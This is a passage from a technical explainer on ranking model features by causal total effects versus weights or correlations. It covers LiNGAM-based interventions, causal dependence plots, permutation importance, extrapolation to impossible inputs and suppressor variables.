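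Shimokawa calls this post-treatment bias because it comes from adjusting for something the feature affects, and Shimokawa also derives its size. In this example, the bias is minus the false coefficient of X3 times the effect of X1 on X3, or −1.18 × 0.86 = −1.01, which accounts for the whole drop. X3 is a collider here because both X1 and X2 affect it, but Shimokawa shows that adjusting for a non-collider can also cause this bias.

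### Setting a feature to reach a chosen prediction

Suppose somebody wants to raise the average prediction from 0 to 1.96 by changing X1. If they look only at the model, they will hold the other inputs at their present values and solve for the one they want to change:

x_i = (d − w0 − Σ_{j≠i} w_j·x_j) / w_i

Here d is the desired prediction and w0 is the model's constant, which is zero in this example. The required value of X1 is 1.96/0.5 = 3.92. But setting the real X1 to 3.92 also raises the average of X2 to 2.35, so the average prediction becomes 0.5 × 3.92 + 0.8 × 2.35 = 3.84, almost twice the desired 1.96.

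Dividing by the total effect instead gives X1 = 1.96/0.98 = 2. With X1 set to 2, X2 averages 1.2, so the average prediction is 0.5 × 2 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.96, as intended.

Both calculations give 2.45 for X2, because X2 affects no other input that the model uses. No value of X3 would work. X1 therefore needs the smallest change, which is why Blöbaum and Shimizu choose the feature with the largest total effect. They add that one could intervene on another feature instead, for example if the first choice is hard to change.

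The variables in real data rarely have means of zero, so the full algorithm has to keep track of averages as well as effects. Let Xi be the feature to change and c the value to find. After the intervention, the average of every variable Xj has the form m_j + α_j·c, where α_j is the total effect of Xi on Xj and m_j is the part that does not depend on c. The algorithm finds these two numbers for each variable in turn:

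1. For Xi itself, m is 0 and α is 1.
2. Any other variable without causes keeps its usual average as m, and its α is 0.
3. The remaining variables follow in causal order, each after all of its causes. To get α for a variable, multiply each cause's α by the strength of its arrow and add up the results. To get m, do the same with the causes' m, then add the average of the variable's own noise.
4. The average prediction is now w0 + Σ w_j·m_j + c·Σ w_j·α_j. Set it equal to d and solve for c:

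c = (d − w0 − Σ_j w_j·m_j) / (Σ_j w_j·α_j)

The denominator is the total effect of Xi on the prediction, so there is no solution if that effect is zero, as it is for carbohydrates in the breakfast example.

Step 3 needs the average noise in each variable, which is the variable's own average minus what its causes contribute:

E[N_j] = E[X_j] − Σ_k b_jk·E[X_k]

The same algorithm works for one person if the analyst replaces the averages with that person's values. Someone with X1 = 1 and X2 = 1 has a prediction of 1.3. X1 accounts for 0.6 of their X2, so their noise term N2 is 0.4. Raising their prediction to 2.28 requires raising X1 to 2, which also raises X2 to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 = 1.6. Dividing the desired change in the prediction by X1's weight alone would have given X1 = 2.96, because that calculation ignores the change in X2.

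*Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) makes the same point about advice to people denied a loan by a bank's model. Advice based only on the model might be to raise their salary by a third, to $100,000, or their bank balance by a fifth, to $30,000. But if a higher salary also raises the bank balance, a smaller salary increase may be enough. In the paper's other example, a team wants a larger rice harvest, and following such advice may not produce the desired prediction.

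The calculated value can also be impossible, because the algorithm does not limit a variable to its real range. Blöbaum and Shimizu leave this problem open, but they also state the task as minimising the squared gap between the average prediction and the target, which makes limits easier to add. Tanaka and colleagues had already included limits in a related problem, where the intervention changes the strengths of the arrows in a linear system.

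### Tests on simulated graphs

Blöbaum and Shimizu tested the third step of their method on 1,000 random linear graphs. Each graph had 70 variables, 20 of them without causes. For each graph, they picked one variable at random as the target and split its values at the median into class 0 and class 1. They then trained a logistic regression on 1,000 samples to predict the class from the other variables.

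In a logistic regression, the linear quantity is the log-odds of class 1, which takes the place of the prediction in the formulas above:

ln( P(Y = 1 | X) / (1 − P(Y = 1 | X)) ) = w0 + Σ_j w_j·X_j

The paper prints P(Y = 0 | X) in the denominator, which would make the log-odds zero in every case. The classifier assigns a case to class 1 when its log-odds are above zero, so a positive target d corresponds to class 1. Blöbaum and Shimizu set one feature to the calculated value, generated 1,000 new samples from the altered system, and counted how many the classifier put in class 1. Before the intervention, about half of the cases belonged to each class.

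When the calculation used the graph, the share of cases in class 1 kept rising with d, and Blöbaum and Shimizu conclude that they could make it as high as they liked. A higher target raises the share because noise scatters the individual predictions around their average. If Ŷ in the three-feature system were the log-odds and the noise were normal, the predictions after setting X1 would have a standard deviation of 0.64. A target of 0 would then put half of the cases in class 1, a target of 0.64 would put 84% there, and a target of 1.28 would put about 98% there.

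When the calculation ignored the graph and used only the weights, about 68% of the new samples ended up in class 1, even for high targets. Blöbaum and Shimizu do not explain why the share stops there, but a possible reason follows from the formulas. Dividing by the weight w_i changes the average log-odds by t_i/w_i times the intended amount. If that ratio is above 1, the change overshoots, which does no harm when the log-odds only have to exceed zero. But if the weight and the total effect have opposite signs, the intervention moves the log-odds in the wrong direction, and a higher target moves them further. A plateau at 68% would be consistent with the signs disagreeing in about a third of the graphs.

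The experiment did not test the choice of feature, because both calculations changed the feature with the largest total effect on the prediction, and no run chose a feature by its weight or correlation. Success was also measured by the classifier's output, so the results do not show how often the target variable itself moved to the desired side of its median.

### Cylinders, pounds and the choice of units

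Blöbaum and Shimizu demonstrated the calculation on real data from Auto-MPG, a public data set on the fuel economy of 398 cars, leaving out six cars with missing values. They used linear regression to predict miles per gallon from the number of cylinders, weight, displacement, horsepower and acceleration. They obtained B from the same data with LiNGAM (Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model), a method for learning linear causal graphs that Shimizu helped develop.

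The number of cylinders had the largest total effect on the prediction. The method's recommended number of cylinders was eight for 15 miles per gallon, six for 21 and four for 30. These figures must be rounded, because the number falls by two over both intervals, while a linear formula would give a larger drop from 21 to 30 than from 15 to 21. When Blöbaum and Shimizu used the weights alone, they got absurd answers, such as a negative number of cylinders.

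Blöbaum and Shimizu only judged whether the recommended interventions on cars made sense. They say a proper test would require carrying out the interventions and recording the data again. They also note that if a model predicted the number of cylinders from a car's other features, changing those features would change the prediction but not the actual number of cylinders. They recommend using only the outcome's direct causes as model inputs when the goal is to change the outcome itself.

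Cylinders may rank first partly because of the units. A total effect is the change in the prediction per unit of the feature, and one cylinder is a big difference between two cars, while one pound of weight is negligible. The paper does not mention standardising the features, and it gives its recommendations in actual cylinders. If the effects were also measured per cylinder and per pound, the comparison strongly favoured cylinders. Recording weight in tons of 2,000 pounds would multiply its effect by 2,000 without changing the cars or the predictions.

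The three-feature system has the same weakness. Recording X1 in units a tenth of the size, such as millimetres instead of centimetres, would reduce its total effect to 0.098 per unit, and X2 would rank first. The ranking can't be justified by arguing that the top feature needs the smallest change, because the size of a change also depends on the units.

A common remedy is to multiply each total effect by the feature's standard deviation, which gives the change in the prediction for a typical difference between cases. The ranking then no longer depends on the units, but it does depend on the population. In a fleet where every car has four cylinders, the standard deviation is zero, so cylinders would drop to the bottom of the ranking even though the model and the causal graph are unchanged. How much a feature varies may also have little to do with how hard it is to change. Someone choosing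 what to change in practice would do better to compare changes that are about equally hard to make, or the largest feasible change to each feature.

### The implementation in the LiNGAM package

The Python package LiNGAM implements the method. The user supplies the data, a trained model and either a graph the package has learned or their own matrix B. For each variable, the function `estimate_effects_on_prediction` calculates the prediction with that variable set to its mean and to one standard deviation above and below it, using B to update the other variables each time. It therefore ranks features by their effect per standard deviation, whereas the paper calculates effects per unit.

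The function's reference page, LiNGAM's *CausalEffect*, describes two signed differences for each variable, one for the step up and one for the step down, but the code returns their absolute values. These are enough to rank the features, but not to tell whether raising a feature raises or lowers the prediction, which the user has to calculate separately. For the three-feature system, the function would return 0.98, 0.80 and 0, once for each step.

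With a linear model, the two numbers for a variable are equal except for rounding. With a classifier they can differ, because the code measures changes in the class probabilities instead of the log-odds. The function also accepts non-linear models, but it passes them the average value of each input. The prediction for average inputs equals the average prediction only if the model is linear.

The LiNGAM package's tutorial, *Causal Effect on predicted variables*, repeats the car example and prints "cylinders" as the feature with the greatest influence, but the code that selects this name has a mistake. It finds the position of the largest number in the whole table of effects, which has two entries per variable, then uses that position to look up a name in a list with one entry per variable. If the columns are in the data set's usual order, with fuel economy first and cylinders second, the code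 prints "cylinders" when the largest number is the second entry for fuel economy, which is the target itself.

The target is in the table because the function sets every variable in turn, including the one that the model predicts. Fuel economy can affect its own prediction if the learned graph has arrows from it to other features, which does happen. The *Causal Discovery example* from DoWhy, another Python package for causal inference, fits a LiNGAM graph to the same car data and uses it to estimate that each extra mile per gallon makes a car 39 pounds lighter, although in reality weight affects fuel economy. The tutorial's output therefore doesn't confirm that cylinders come first. A user can get a correct ranking by deleting the target's row and comparing the larger of the two numbers in each remaining row.

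A second function, `estimate_optimal_intervention`, calculates the value a feature needs for a desired prediction. The tutorial uses it to find that a prediction of 15 miles per gallon requires 7.871 cylinders, which agrees with the paper's figure of eight. The function follows the algorithm above but accepts only linear regression, so it cannot repeat the paper's experiments with classifiers. Its test for variables without causes is unreliable because it checks whether the entries in a row of B add to zero. If a user enters a matrix in which one variable has causes of strength 1 and −1, the function treats that variable as having no causes and can return the wrong value.

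## How is the effect measured when the model is not linear?

When relations are not linear, the effect of adding one unit to a feature depends on the feature's starting value, so a single number can't describe it. Instead, the effect is a curve that gives the average prediction after an intervention sets the feature to x, for each value x of interest.

Take two features. X1 has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and it affects X2:

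X2 = X1 + N

N is independent noise, also with mean 0 and variance 1. The predictor receives both features but uses only the second:

Ŷ = X2²

X1 has a direct curve and a total curve, and they look nothing alike.

### The direct effect: overwriting one column

The partial dependence plot, which Zhao and Hastie used for house prices, shows the direct effect. Making one takes a table of records and a predictor that the analyst can run:

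1. Choose a grid of values for the feature, such as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.
2. Write the first grid value into the feature's column in every row, and leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the predictor on every altered row and average the outputs. The average is one point on the curve.
4. Do the same for the other grid values and connect the points.

In symbols, with n records and x_i,−j for the entries of record i other than feature j,

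PD_j(x) = (1/n) Σ_i f(x, x_i,−j)

Keeping each row's outputs separate gives one curve per row, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves.

Overwriting the X1 column doesn't change the prediction, because the predictor doesn't use X1. The direct curve for X1 is therefore flat at 2, the average of X2². For X2, every case has the same curve, x².

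Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue against such methods in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, but they also explain why the methods are popular. The methods take little computation, work with any model, and have no settings to tune. They also give sensible answers in simple cases. For a linear model, the partial dependence plot of a feature is a straight line whose slope is that feature's weight. If the model adds a function of one feature to a function of the others, the plot recovers the first function up to a constant.

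### The total effect: simulating the consequences

The total curve also requires the structural equations that link the features. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, describe how to compute it by simulation. For each record and each grid value, the analyst does the following:

1. Infer the record's noise. A case with X1 = 1 and X2 = 1.5 has N = 0.5.
2. Set the feature to the grid value, say X1 = 2.
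3. Recompute the feature's descendants in causal order, using the same noise. Here X2 becomes 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Any feature that X1 does not affect keeps its recorded value.
4. Run the predictor on the result. The prediction for this case rises from 1.5² = 2.25 to 2.5² = 6.25.

Averaging over all the cases gives the total curve:

E[Ŷ | do(X1 = x)] = E[(x + N)²] = x² + 2x·E[N] + E[N²] = x² + 1

| X1 set to | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
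|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct curve | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total curve | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Moving X1 from 0 to 2 therefore raises the average prediction by 4, although the direct curve is flat. Moving it from −2 to 2 leaves the average prediction unchanged. The slope of the total curve at x is 2x, which averages to zero over a population that is symmetric around zero. Regressing the prediction on X1, as in the linear method, would also give a coefficient of zero. That is the correct average slope, but ranking features by it would put X1 at the bottom.

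The noise matters even when the analyst wants only the average curve. Feeding the predictor the average value of X2 would give x² instead of x² + 1. Here the error is the same at every x, so it cancels when the analyst compares two points, but it would not cancel if the noise in X2 grew with X1.

An analyst can infer the noise by subtraction only if the equation adds the noise to the other terms. With other equations, several noise values may fit the same record, in which case Loftus and colleagues use the distribution of the noise given the record. An analyst who needs only the average curve can skip the inference and draw new noise from its distribution in the population.

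### Causal dependence plots

Loftus and colleagues treat both curves as members of one family, which they call causal dependence plots. The user adds the prediction to a causal model of the features, as in the linear method, and chooses an intervention. Three of the plots are:

- The *total dependence plot* sets the feature and lets its descendants respond.
- The *natural direct dependence plot* sets the feature and then returns its descendants to their recorded values.
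- The *partially controlled dependence plot* sets the feature, holds some other variables at chosen constants for every case, and lets the rest respond.

In the example above, a partially controlled plot for X1 with X2 held at 3 is a flat line at 9.

Loftus and colleagues prove that the natural direct dependence plot is identical to a partial dependence plot with its individual curves. Setting the feature may change its descendants, but the second intervention undoes those changes. This leaves the original record with only that feature's value replaced, as in step 2 of the partial dependence recipe. The result holds for any causal graph and is consistent with what Janzing and colleagues had found by adjusting for the other inputs.

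Their main example has three variables: parents' income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S. Income is uniform between 0 and 1.5, and the equations are

F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

Under these equations, raising P from 0 to 1.5 lowers the average salary by 2.25 if funding stays fixed, but increases it by 4.5 if funding responds.

Loftus and colleagues trained two models to predict S from income P and funding F. The linear model's total dependence plot is curved because funding is a cubic function of income. The random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, has a direct curve that rises with income, whereas the true direct effect falls. This is probably because funding follows income closely in the data, so the forest had few cases showing how income affects S at a given level of funding. The forest's total curve rises more steeply and is closer to the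 truth.

Ordinary accuracy checks would not have revealed the forest's mistake. Loftus and colleagues plotted its errors against income and against funding and found no trend in either plot, but the errors showed a trend when they simulated interventions on income.

The two curves can also slope in opposite directions on real data. The same paper uses measurements of signalling proteins in human cells, a published causal graph, and a neural network that predicts the level of one protein, p44/42, from the others. Raising the level of another protein, PKA, lowers the average prediction if the other inputs stay fixed, but raises it if PKA's descendants in the graph respond. If the graph and network are right, a biologist who used the partial dependence plot to choose an experiment would expect the wrong sign for PKA's effect on p44/42.

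### From a curve to a ranking

A ranking needs one number per feature, and there are several ways to get a number from a curve:

- The *contrast* is the difference in height between two chosen values of the feature.
- The *range* is the highest point minus the lowest.
- The *spread* is the standard deviation of the curve's height when the feature varies as it does in the population.
- The *mean absolute change per case* comes from the individual curves. Replace the feature in each case with a value drawn at random from the population, record the size of the change in the prediction without its sign, and average.

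The choice can reorder the features completely. Suppose a model predicts a household's daily electricity use in kilowatt-hours by adding three contributions. Cold, mild and hot days are equally common and add 6, 0 and 6 respectively. Households are equally likely to have one, two or three residents, and each resident adds 2. One household in a hundred has a heated pool, which adds 20. The three features are independent, so direct and total effects are the same.

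| Feature | Contrast, lowest to highest value | Range | Spread | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 | 6 | **2.83** | **2.67** |
| Residents | 4 | 4 | 1.63 | 1.78 |
| Heated pool | **20** | **20** | 1.99 | 0.40 |

The features rank in a different order in every column. The contrast between cold and hot days does not detect the effect of temperature, because the curve falls and then rises again. The range does detect it, but puts the pool first because it does not depend on how common each value is. The range also depends on the grid, since one extreme value can increase it a lot. The spread and the mean absolute change both account for how rare pools are, but rarity reduces the spread less because squaring the differences before averaging gives more weight to a few large differences.

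An analyst should use the spread or the mean absolute change to explain why predictions differ between households. When advising one household, the analyst should use a contrast between the feature's current value and a value the household could realistically reach. Calling a feature "the most important" means little unless the analyst names the measure and, for a contrast, the two values.

For the squared predictor, the ranking also depends on how the curves are summarized. The total curves of X1 and X2 both rise by 4 between 0 and 2, so they rank equally on this contrast. The spread is larger for X2 (2.83) than for X1 (1.41) because X2 varies more in the population.

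### A zero average effect with a large effect on every case

In the household example, each feature's individual curves were parallel, so averaging them lost nothing. When features interact, the average can hide everything. Let A and B be independent fair bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the predictor compute their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match:

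| A | B | Ŷ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

With A set to 1, the output is 1 whenever B is 0, which is half the time. With A set to 0, the output is 1 whenever B is 1, also half the time. The average prediction is 1/2 either way. A therefore has an average effect of zero, and by symmetry so does B, even though flipping either bit always changes the output.

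In the individual curves, as A goes from 0 to 1, the prediction rises from 0 to 1 when B = 0 and falls from 1 to 0 when B = 1. These changes cancel in the average curve, so the contrast, range and spread calculated from it are all zero. The mean absolute change per case is 1/2, because a randomly drawn replacement differs from the original bit half of the time.

A's average effect is zero only because B is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If B were 1 in only 10% of cases, the average output would be 0.9 with A set to 1 and 0.1 with A set to 0, an effect of 0.8. A feature's average effect therefore depends on the distribution of the features it interacts with, as well as on the predictor.

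Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) point out in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* that a partial dependence plot may be flat either because the feature has no influence or because opposite influences in different groups cancel. For this reason, Loftus and colleagues show the individual curves by default. These curves still describe only one feature at a time. Shapley values address the separate problem of dividing the credit for an output between A and B.

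### The average causal effect in neural networks

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, apply the same idea to neural networks. They treat the network as a structural causal model in which each layer causes the next, then eliminate the hidden layers by substitution, which leaves arrows from the inputs to the output. They define the average causal effect of setting input x_i to a as

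ACE(x_i = a) = E[Ŷ | do(x_i = a)] − baseline

The baseline is the average of the first term over all values of a between the input's minimum and maximum, with each value equally likely. An input that never changes the average prediction has an effect of zero at every value of a.

The baseline affects how to read a single value. For X2 in the squared predictor, with a range from −3 to 3, the first term is a² and the baseline is 3, so the effect is −3 at a = 0, 6 at a = 3, and zero at about a = 1.73. A zero at one value means only that the prediction there equals the baseline.

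The method assumes that no input causes another, although inputs may share a hidden cause. Chattopadhyay and colleagues defend this for images, where someone could paint over one part of a picture without changing the neighbouring pixels. Under this assumption, setting one input doesn't change the distribution of the others, so the method computes the partial dependence curve minus a constant. For X1 in the squared predictor, the result is zero at every value. This is the correct direct effect, which doesn't require the assumption, but it is the wrong total effect because X1 causes X2.

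Running the network on all the training data for each value of each input is slow. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore approximate the network near the average input by a second-order Taylor expansion:

E[Ŷ | do(x_i = a)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σ_j Σ_k H_jk · Cov(x_j, x_k)

Here μ is the vector of average input values, except that x_i is set to a. H_jk is the second derivative of f at μ with respect to inputs j and k. Covariances that involve x_i are zero because its value is fixed. For the squared predictor and an intervention on X1, the formula gives 0 + ½ × 2 × 2 = 2, which is exact because the function is quadratic. A polynomial is then fitted to the results at several values of a, so later queries don't need the network. For a network with four hidden layers that classifies handwritten digits, a shortcut that avoids computing H in full reduced the time per calculation from 3.04 seconds to 0.04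 seconds.

The approximation requires a smooth network, but one of the paper's experiments, on the Iris data set of flower measurements, uses rectified linear units, which make the hidden layers piecewise linear. The second derivatives of these layers are zero almost everywhere, so any correction must come from curvature in the output layer. Without that curvature, the formula returns the prediction for average inputs. The resulting curves still agree with the data. Small petals raise the score for the species setosa, medium petals for versicolor, and large petals for virginica. A single slope could not represent the effect on versicolor, because its score rises and then falls as petal size increases.

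Some recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, break the assumption about inputs because each output becomes an input at the next step. For these networks, Chattopadhyay and colleagues set the input's value, rerun the network over each training sequence, and estimate the averages and covariances from the altered sequences. This amounts to the simulation method for total effects, with the network serving as the equation that links one input to later ones.

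They also tested a recurrent network on simulated sequences in which only the first three entries determined the class. The network classified 98.94% of the sequences correctly, but their method estimated that the third entry had no effect. To check this, they replaced one entry at a time with random noise in a million sequences. Replacing the first entry changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none. The method's estimate was correct because the network had learned to classify the sequences without using the third entry, even though that entry was part of the true rule.

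### Inputs that could not occur

Overwriting one column can produce records that describe no real person. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that takes both sex and pregnancy as inputs, where testing the importance of pregnancy requires predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Some combinations are mathematically impossible. Loftus and colleagues note that if a model takes both x and x² as inputs, nobody can change one while holding the other fixed.

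The trouble is that the training data do not determine what a model does with such inputs. Suppose X1 and X2 are always equal, and consider three formulas:

| Formula | Direct effect of X1 | Direct effect of X2 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 0 |
| X2 | 0 | 1 |
| 10·X1 − 9·X2 | 10 | −9 |

All three formulas give the same prediction for every real case, so no accuracy test on real data can distinguish them. They rank the features differently because they give different predictions for cases that never occur. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects to this, arguing that predictions for unfamiliar inputs aren't necessarily relevant to explaining the prediction for a familiar one.

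Total effects avoid part of the problem. If X1 causes X2, setting X1 also changes X2, and the total effect of X1 is 1 under all three formulas. Setting X2 does not change X1, so the total effect of X2 still differs between the formulas. But if somebody actually intervened on X2, the program would receive those unusual combinations, and the user would need to know its output for them.

To test how much this matters in practice, Hooker and Mentch used permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's column and measures how much the model's errors grow. Their simulated outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had a weight of 1, and the others had weights from 0 to 1.5. When the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked them correctly. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, forests and neural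 networks ranked these two above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2, while the linear models kept the correct order.

A simpler simulation shows why. The outcome depended only on x1, but x2 was strongly correlated with x1, so the 200 training points lay near a diagonal line. Shuffling x2 creates points far from that line, such as a high x1 with a low x2. A tree has no training data there, so it returns the average outcome of a nearby group of training points, which may have high or low x1. Shuffling x2 can therefore change the forest's prediction a lot, even though x2 has no effect on the outcome. More data removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

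A dishonest modeller can exploit the same gap. Xin and colleagues altered models to behave differently on unrealistic cases while keeping nearly all their original predictions for real ones, which made the partial dependence plots almost flat. They did this for the driver's age in a model of car-insurance claims, and for age and race in a model of reoffending trained on records from Florida. The method did not need strong correlations. With six simulated features and a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, the altered model kept about 92% of the original predictions. This matters for regulation because insurers that use tree-based models are expected to supply such plots under guidelines for US insurance supervisors.

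Xin and colleagues advise against using partial dependence plots to certify that a model is fair. They recommend checking how strongly the features depend on one another and drawing all the individual curves, which made the manipulation visible in their example. Showing only the 10th and 90th percentiles of the curves largely concealed it.

To keep the test inputs realistic, Hooker and Mentch suggest shuffling a feature only among cases with similar values of the other features, or removing the feature and retraining. Both methods change what is measured. If X1 and X2 are always equal, restricted shuffling never alters either one, so each gets an importance of zero under all three formulas. Retraining produces a new model, whose accuracy shows whether the feature is replaceable but reveals little about how the fixed predictor uses it.

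*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) offers three further methods that reduce or eliminate extrapolation. One uses "knockoffs", artificial copies of the features that preserve their correlations. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise in which the analyst still sets features but evaluates the model only on realistic inputs.

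All such methods need a way to judge which inputs are realistic. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou wrote in the subtitle of *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (2021), a later version of the 2019 paper, that variable importance "requires at least one more model". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that someone must also verify the extra model.

An auditor may still want to know what the program does with unrealistic inputs. Chen and colleagues accept such inputs when an explanation should be true to the model. In the forest example, the forest did use x2, and permutation importance was misleading only as a statement about the outcome. Programs also receive unusual inputs in practice, because people mistype numbers and patients can misreport what they had for breakfast. Janzing and colleagues mention image classifiers, which can fail badly after deliberate changes that look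 minor to a person.

The objection is strongest when an auditor averages realistic and impossible cases together. The auditor can instead sort the altered records by whether similar ones occur in the data and draw a separate curve for each group. For the three formulas above, every altered record with unequal features would fall in the unrealistic group, so the auditor would learn that their rankings differ only because of impossible cases. The sorting again requires a judgement about what is realistic, and Xin and colleagues' result for weakly correlated features suggests that pairwise correlations alone are a poor basis for that judgement.

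## When does the causal ranking differ from the ranking by correlation or by weights?

In the three-feature linear system, correlation, weight and total effect each rank a different feature first. An identity that holds in any linear system explains why such rankings differ.

### What a slope is made of

Suppose somebody sets the feature Xi to x. The prediction is then

Ŷ = t_i·x + R_i

where t_i is the total effect of Xi, and R_i is the sum of all contributions that reach the prediction without passing through Xi. When nobody intervenes, the same equation holds with the feature's ordinary value Xi in place of x. Regressing the prediction on Xi alone gives a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of Xi. Substituting the equation for Ŷ gives

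slope = Cov(Xi, Ŷ) / Var(Xi) = t_i + Cov(Xi, R_i) / Var(Xi)

The last term is the back-door part, the association between Xi and the prediction due to open back-door paths. For X2, the remainder R is 0.5·X1, and its covariance with X2 is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The slope of the prediction on X2 is therefore 1.10, of which 0.80 is X2's causal effect and 0.30 comes from X1.

The total effect also has two parts, the model's weight and the effect through other features:

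| Feature | Weight | Effect through other features | Total effect | Back-door part | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| X2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| X3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Ranking by weight places X1 too low because it leaves out the effect X1 has through other features. Ranking by correlation places X3 first because it includes the non-causal association from back-door paths.

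A feature's correlation with the prediction is its slope multiplied by the feature's standard deviation and divided by the prediction's standard deviation. All three features have a variance of 1, so each correlation is the slope divided by 1.17, the prediction's standard deviation. Unless stated otherwise, the features in the following examples also have a variance of 1, so that the choice of units doesn't affect the rankings.

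### Correlation with the prediction or with the outcome

People who rank features by correlation often use the correlation with the outcome Y rather than with the prediction Ŷ. For a linear model fitted by least squares, the two rankings are the same on the training data. The model's errors are uncorrelated with every input in that data, because otherwise a different weight would fit better. Each input therefore has the same covariance with Ŷ as with Y, and its two correlations differ only by a factor that is the same for every input.

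Statisticians call the correlation between an input and the fitted prediction a structure coefficient. *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients* repeats earlier advice to report these coefficients, or plain correlations, next to the weights. A low weight with a high structure coefficient suggests correlated inputs, and a high weight with a low structure coefficient suggests suppression.

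With other models, a feature's correlation with the outcome can differ greatly from its correlation with the prediction. If the outcome is the sum of two independent features with equal variance and the model uses only the first, the second has a correlation of 0.71 with the outcome and none with the prediction. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) base their explanation method on the model's output because, they write, using the true labels would "explain the task, not the model". Correlations below are with the prediction unless stated otherwise.

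### When the rankings agree

If no feature affects another and no two features share a cause, the features are independent and all three rankings agree. Each feature's effect through other features and its back-door part are then both zero, so its weight, total effect and slope are equal.

When features share causes but none affects another, even through the outcome, changing one feature has no effect on the prediction through the others. Weights then match total effects, but correlations may not, because the shared causes can make the features correlated.

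If no feature has an open back-door path to the prediction, correlations match total effects, but weights may not. This condition fails whenever a model uses both X1 and X2 and X1 affects X2, because the path X2 ← X1 → Ŷ is then open. It can hold in chains such as X1 → X2 → Ŷ, where the model uses only the last feature. If the features are standardised, no earlier feature in such a chain can have a larger effect than the last, so the feature with the largest weight still has the largest effect. But the earlier features have zero weight even though they affect the prediction.

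### Small graphs that change the ranking

Suppose a model uses three features. X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.6, and X2 has a weight of 0.8. X3 is independent of both and has a weight of 0.4, so its slope and total effect are also 0.4. Whether X1 ranks above X3 depends on the measure, on the weight of X1 and on the reason why X1 and X2 are correlated. Bold marks the numbers that put X1 ahead of X3, ignoring signs:

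| Relation between X1 and X2 | Weight of X1 | Slope on X1 | Total effect of X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause: X1 ← Z → X2 | 0.30 | **0.78** | 0.30 |
| By-product that the model ignores: X1 ← X2 | 0 | **0.48** | 0 |
| Cause that acts through a mediator: X1 → X2 | 0 | **0.48** | **0.48** |
| Opposing direct and indirect effects: X1 → X2 | **−0.48** | 0 | 0 |
| Suppressor that shares noise: X1 ← D → X2 | **−0.48** | 0 | **−0.48** |

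With a common cause, X1 has a small effect of its own, and X2 adds 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to X1's association with the prediction. A by-product that the model ignores gets the same 0.48 from X2 but, like X3 in the three-feature system, has no effect on the prediction.

X1 has the same weight and correlations whether it is a by-product or a cause that acts through a mediator. The two cases differ only in the direction of the causal arrow, which determines whether changing X1 has any effect. Comparing weights with structure coefficients can therefore show that inputs are correlated, but not whether a low-weight feature is worth changing.

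An upstream cause can even have the largest total effect. Suppose X1 affects three other features with a strength of 0.8 each, and the model's weights are 0.4 for each of those features and zero for X1. The total effect of X1 is then 3 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.96, while each of the other three has a total effect of 0.4. X1 also ranks first by correlation, but only narrowly, because each of the others has a slope of 0.91, of which 0.51 comes through X1.

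*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) simulates several such systems, each with 18 features, 12 of them pure noise. In one system, the outcome depended on three features, each of which had a noisy copy with no influence on the outcome. The copies scored as important by correlation but not by the Lasso, a regression method that drops redundant features. In another system, the features formed chains of three, and only the last link affected the outcome directly. The earlier links scored high on correlation, this time correctly, because changing an earlier link changes the last one and therefore the outcome.

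When direct and indirect effects oppose each other, as they did for carbohydrates in the breakfast example, the model subtracts what X1 adds to X2. If X1 and X2 instead share a source of noise D, the weight and the slope stay the same, but setting X1 no longer changes X2, so the total effect of X1 is just its direct effect, −0.48.

Near-duplicate features cause a different problem, because how weight is split among them depends on the training method. Suppose two thermometers agree almost perfectly, and the outcome rises by 1 with the temperature and by 0.7 with the humidity. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared weights, which is smallest when the weight is split equally between the thermometers, so each gets about 0.5 and humidity ranks first. The Lasso penalises the sum of absolute weights, which splitting does not reduce. It tends to give a weight of about 1 to whichever thermometer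 fits slightly better and zero to the other, so the better-fitting thermometer ranks first. By correlation, both thermometers rank above humidity in both models.

Neither thermometer affects the other, so their total effects equal their weights, and the causal ranking changes with the training method just as the ranking by weights does. It should change, because the two models would respond differently to a faulty thermometer. Intervening on the temperature itself changes both models' predictions by about 1. An analyst can therefore get a ranking that does not depend on the penalty by adding the temperature to the graph and ranking it instead of the two readings.

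### Suppressor variables

Carbohydrates were a suppressor variable in the breakfast example. Martin and Haufe cite work on such variables from as early as 1941. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* gives the classical definition of a suppressor as a variable that has zero correlation with the outcome but improves the fit of a regression.

Stefan Haufe and colleagues described the standard example in 2014, in a paper on interpreting brain recordings. Suppose a sensor picks up a signal s, which is also the outcome, together with noise d. Another sensor picks up only the noise:

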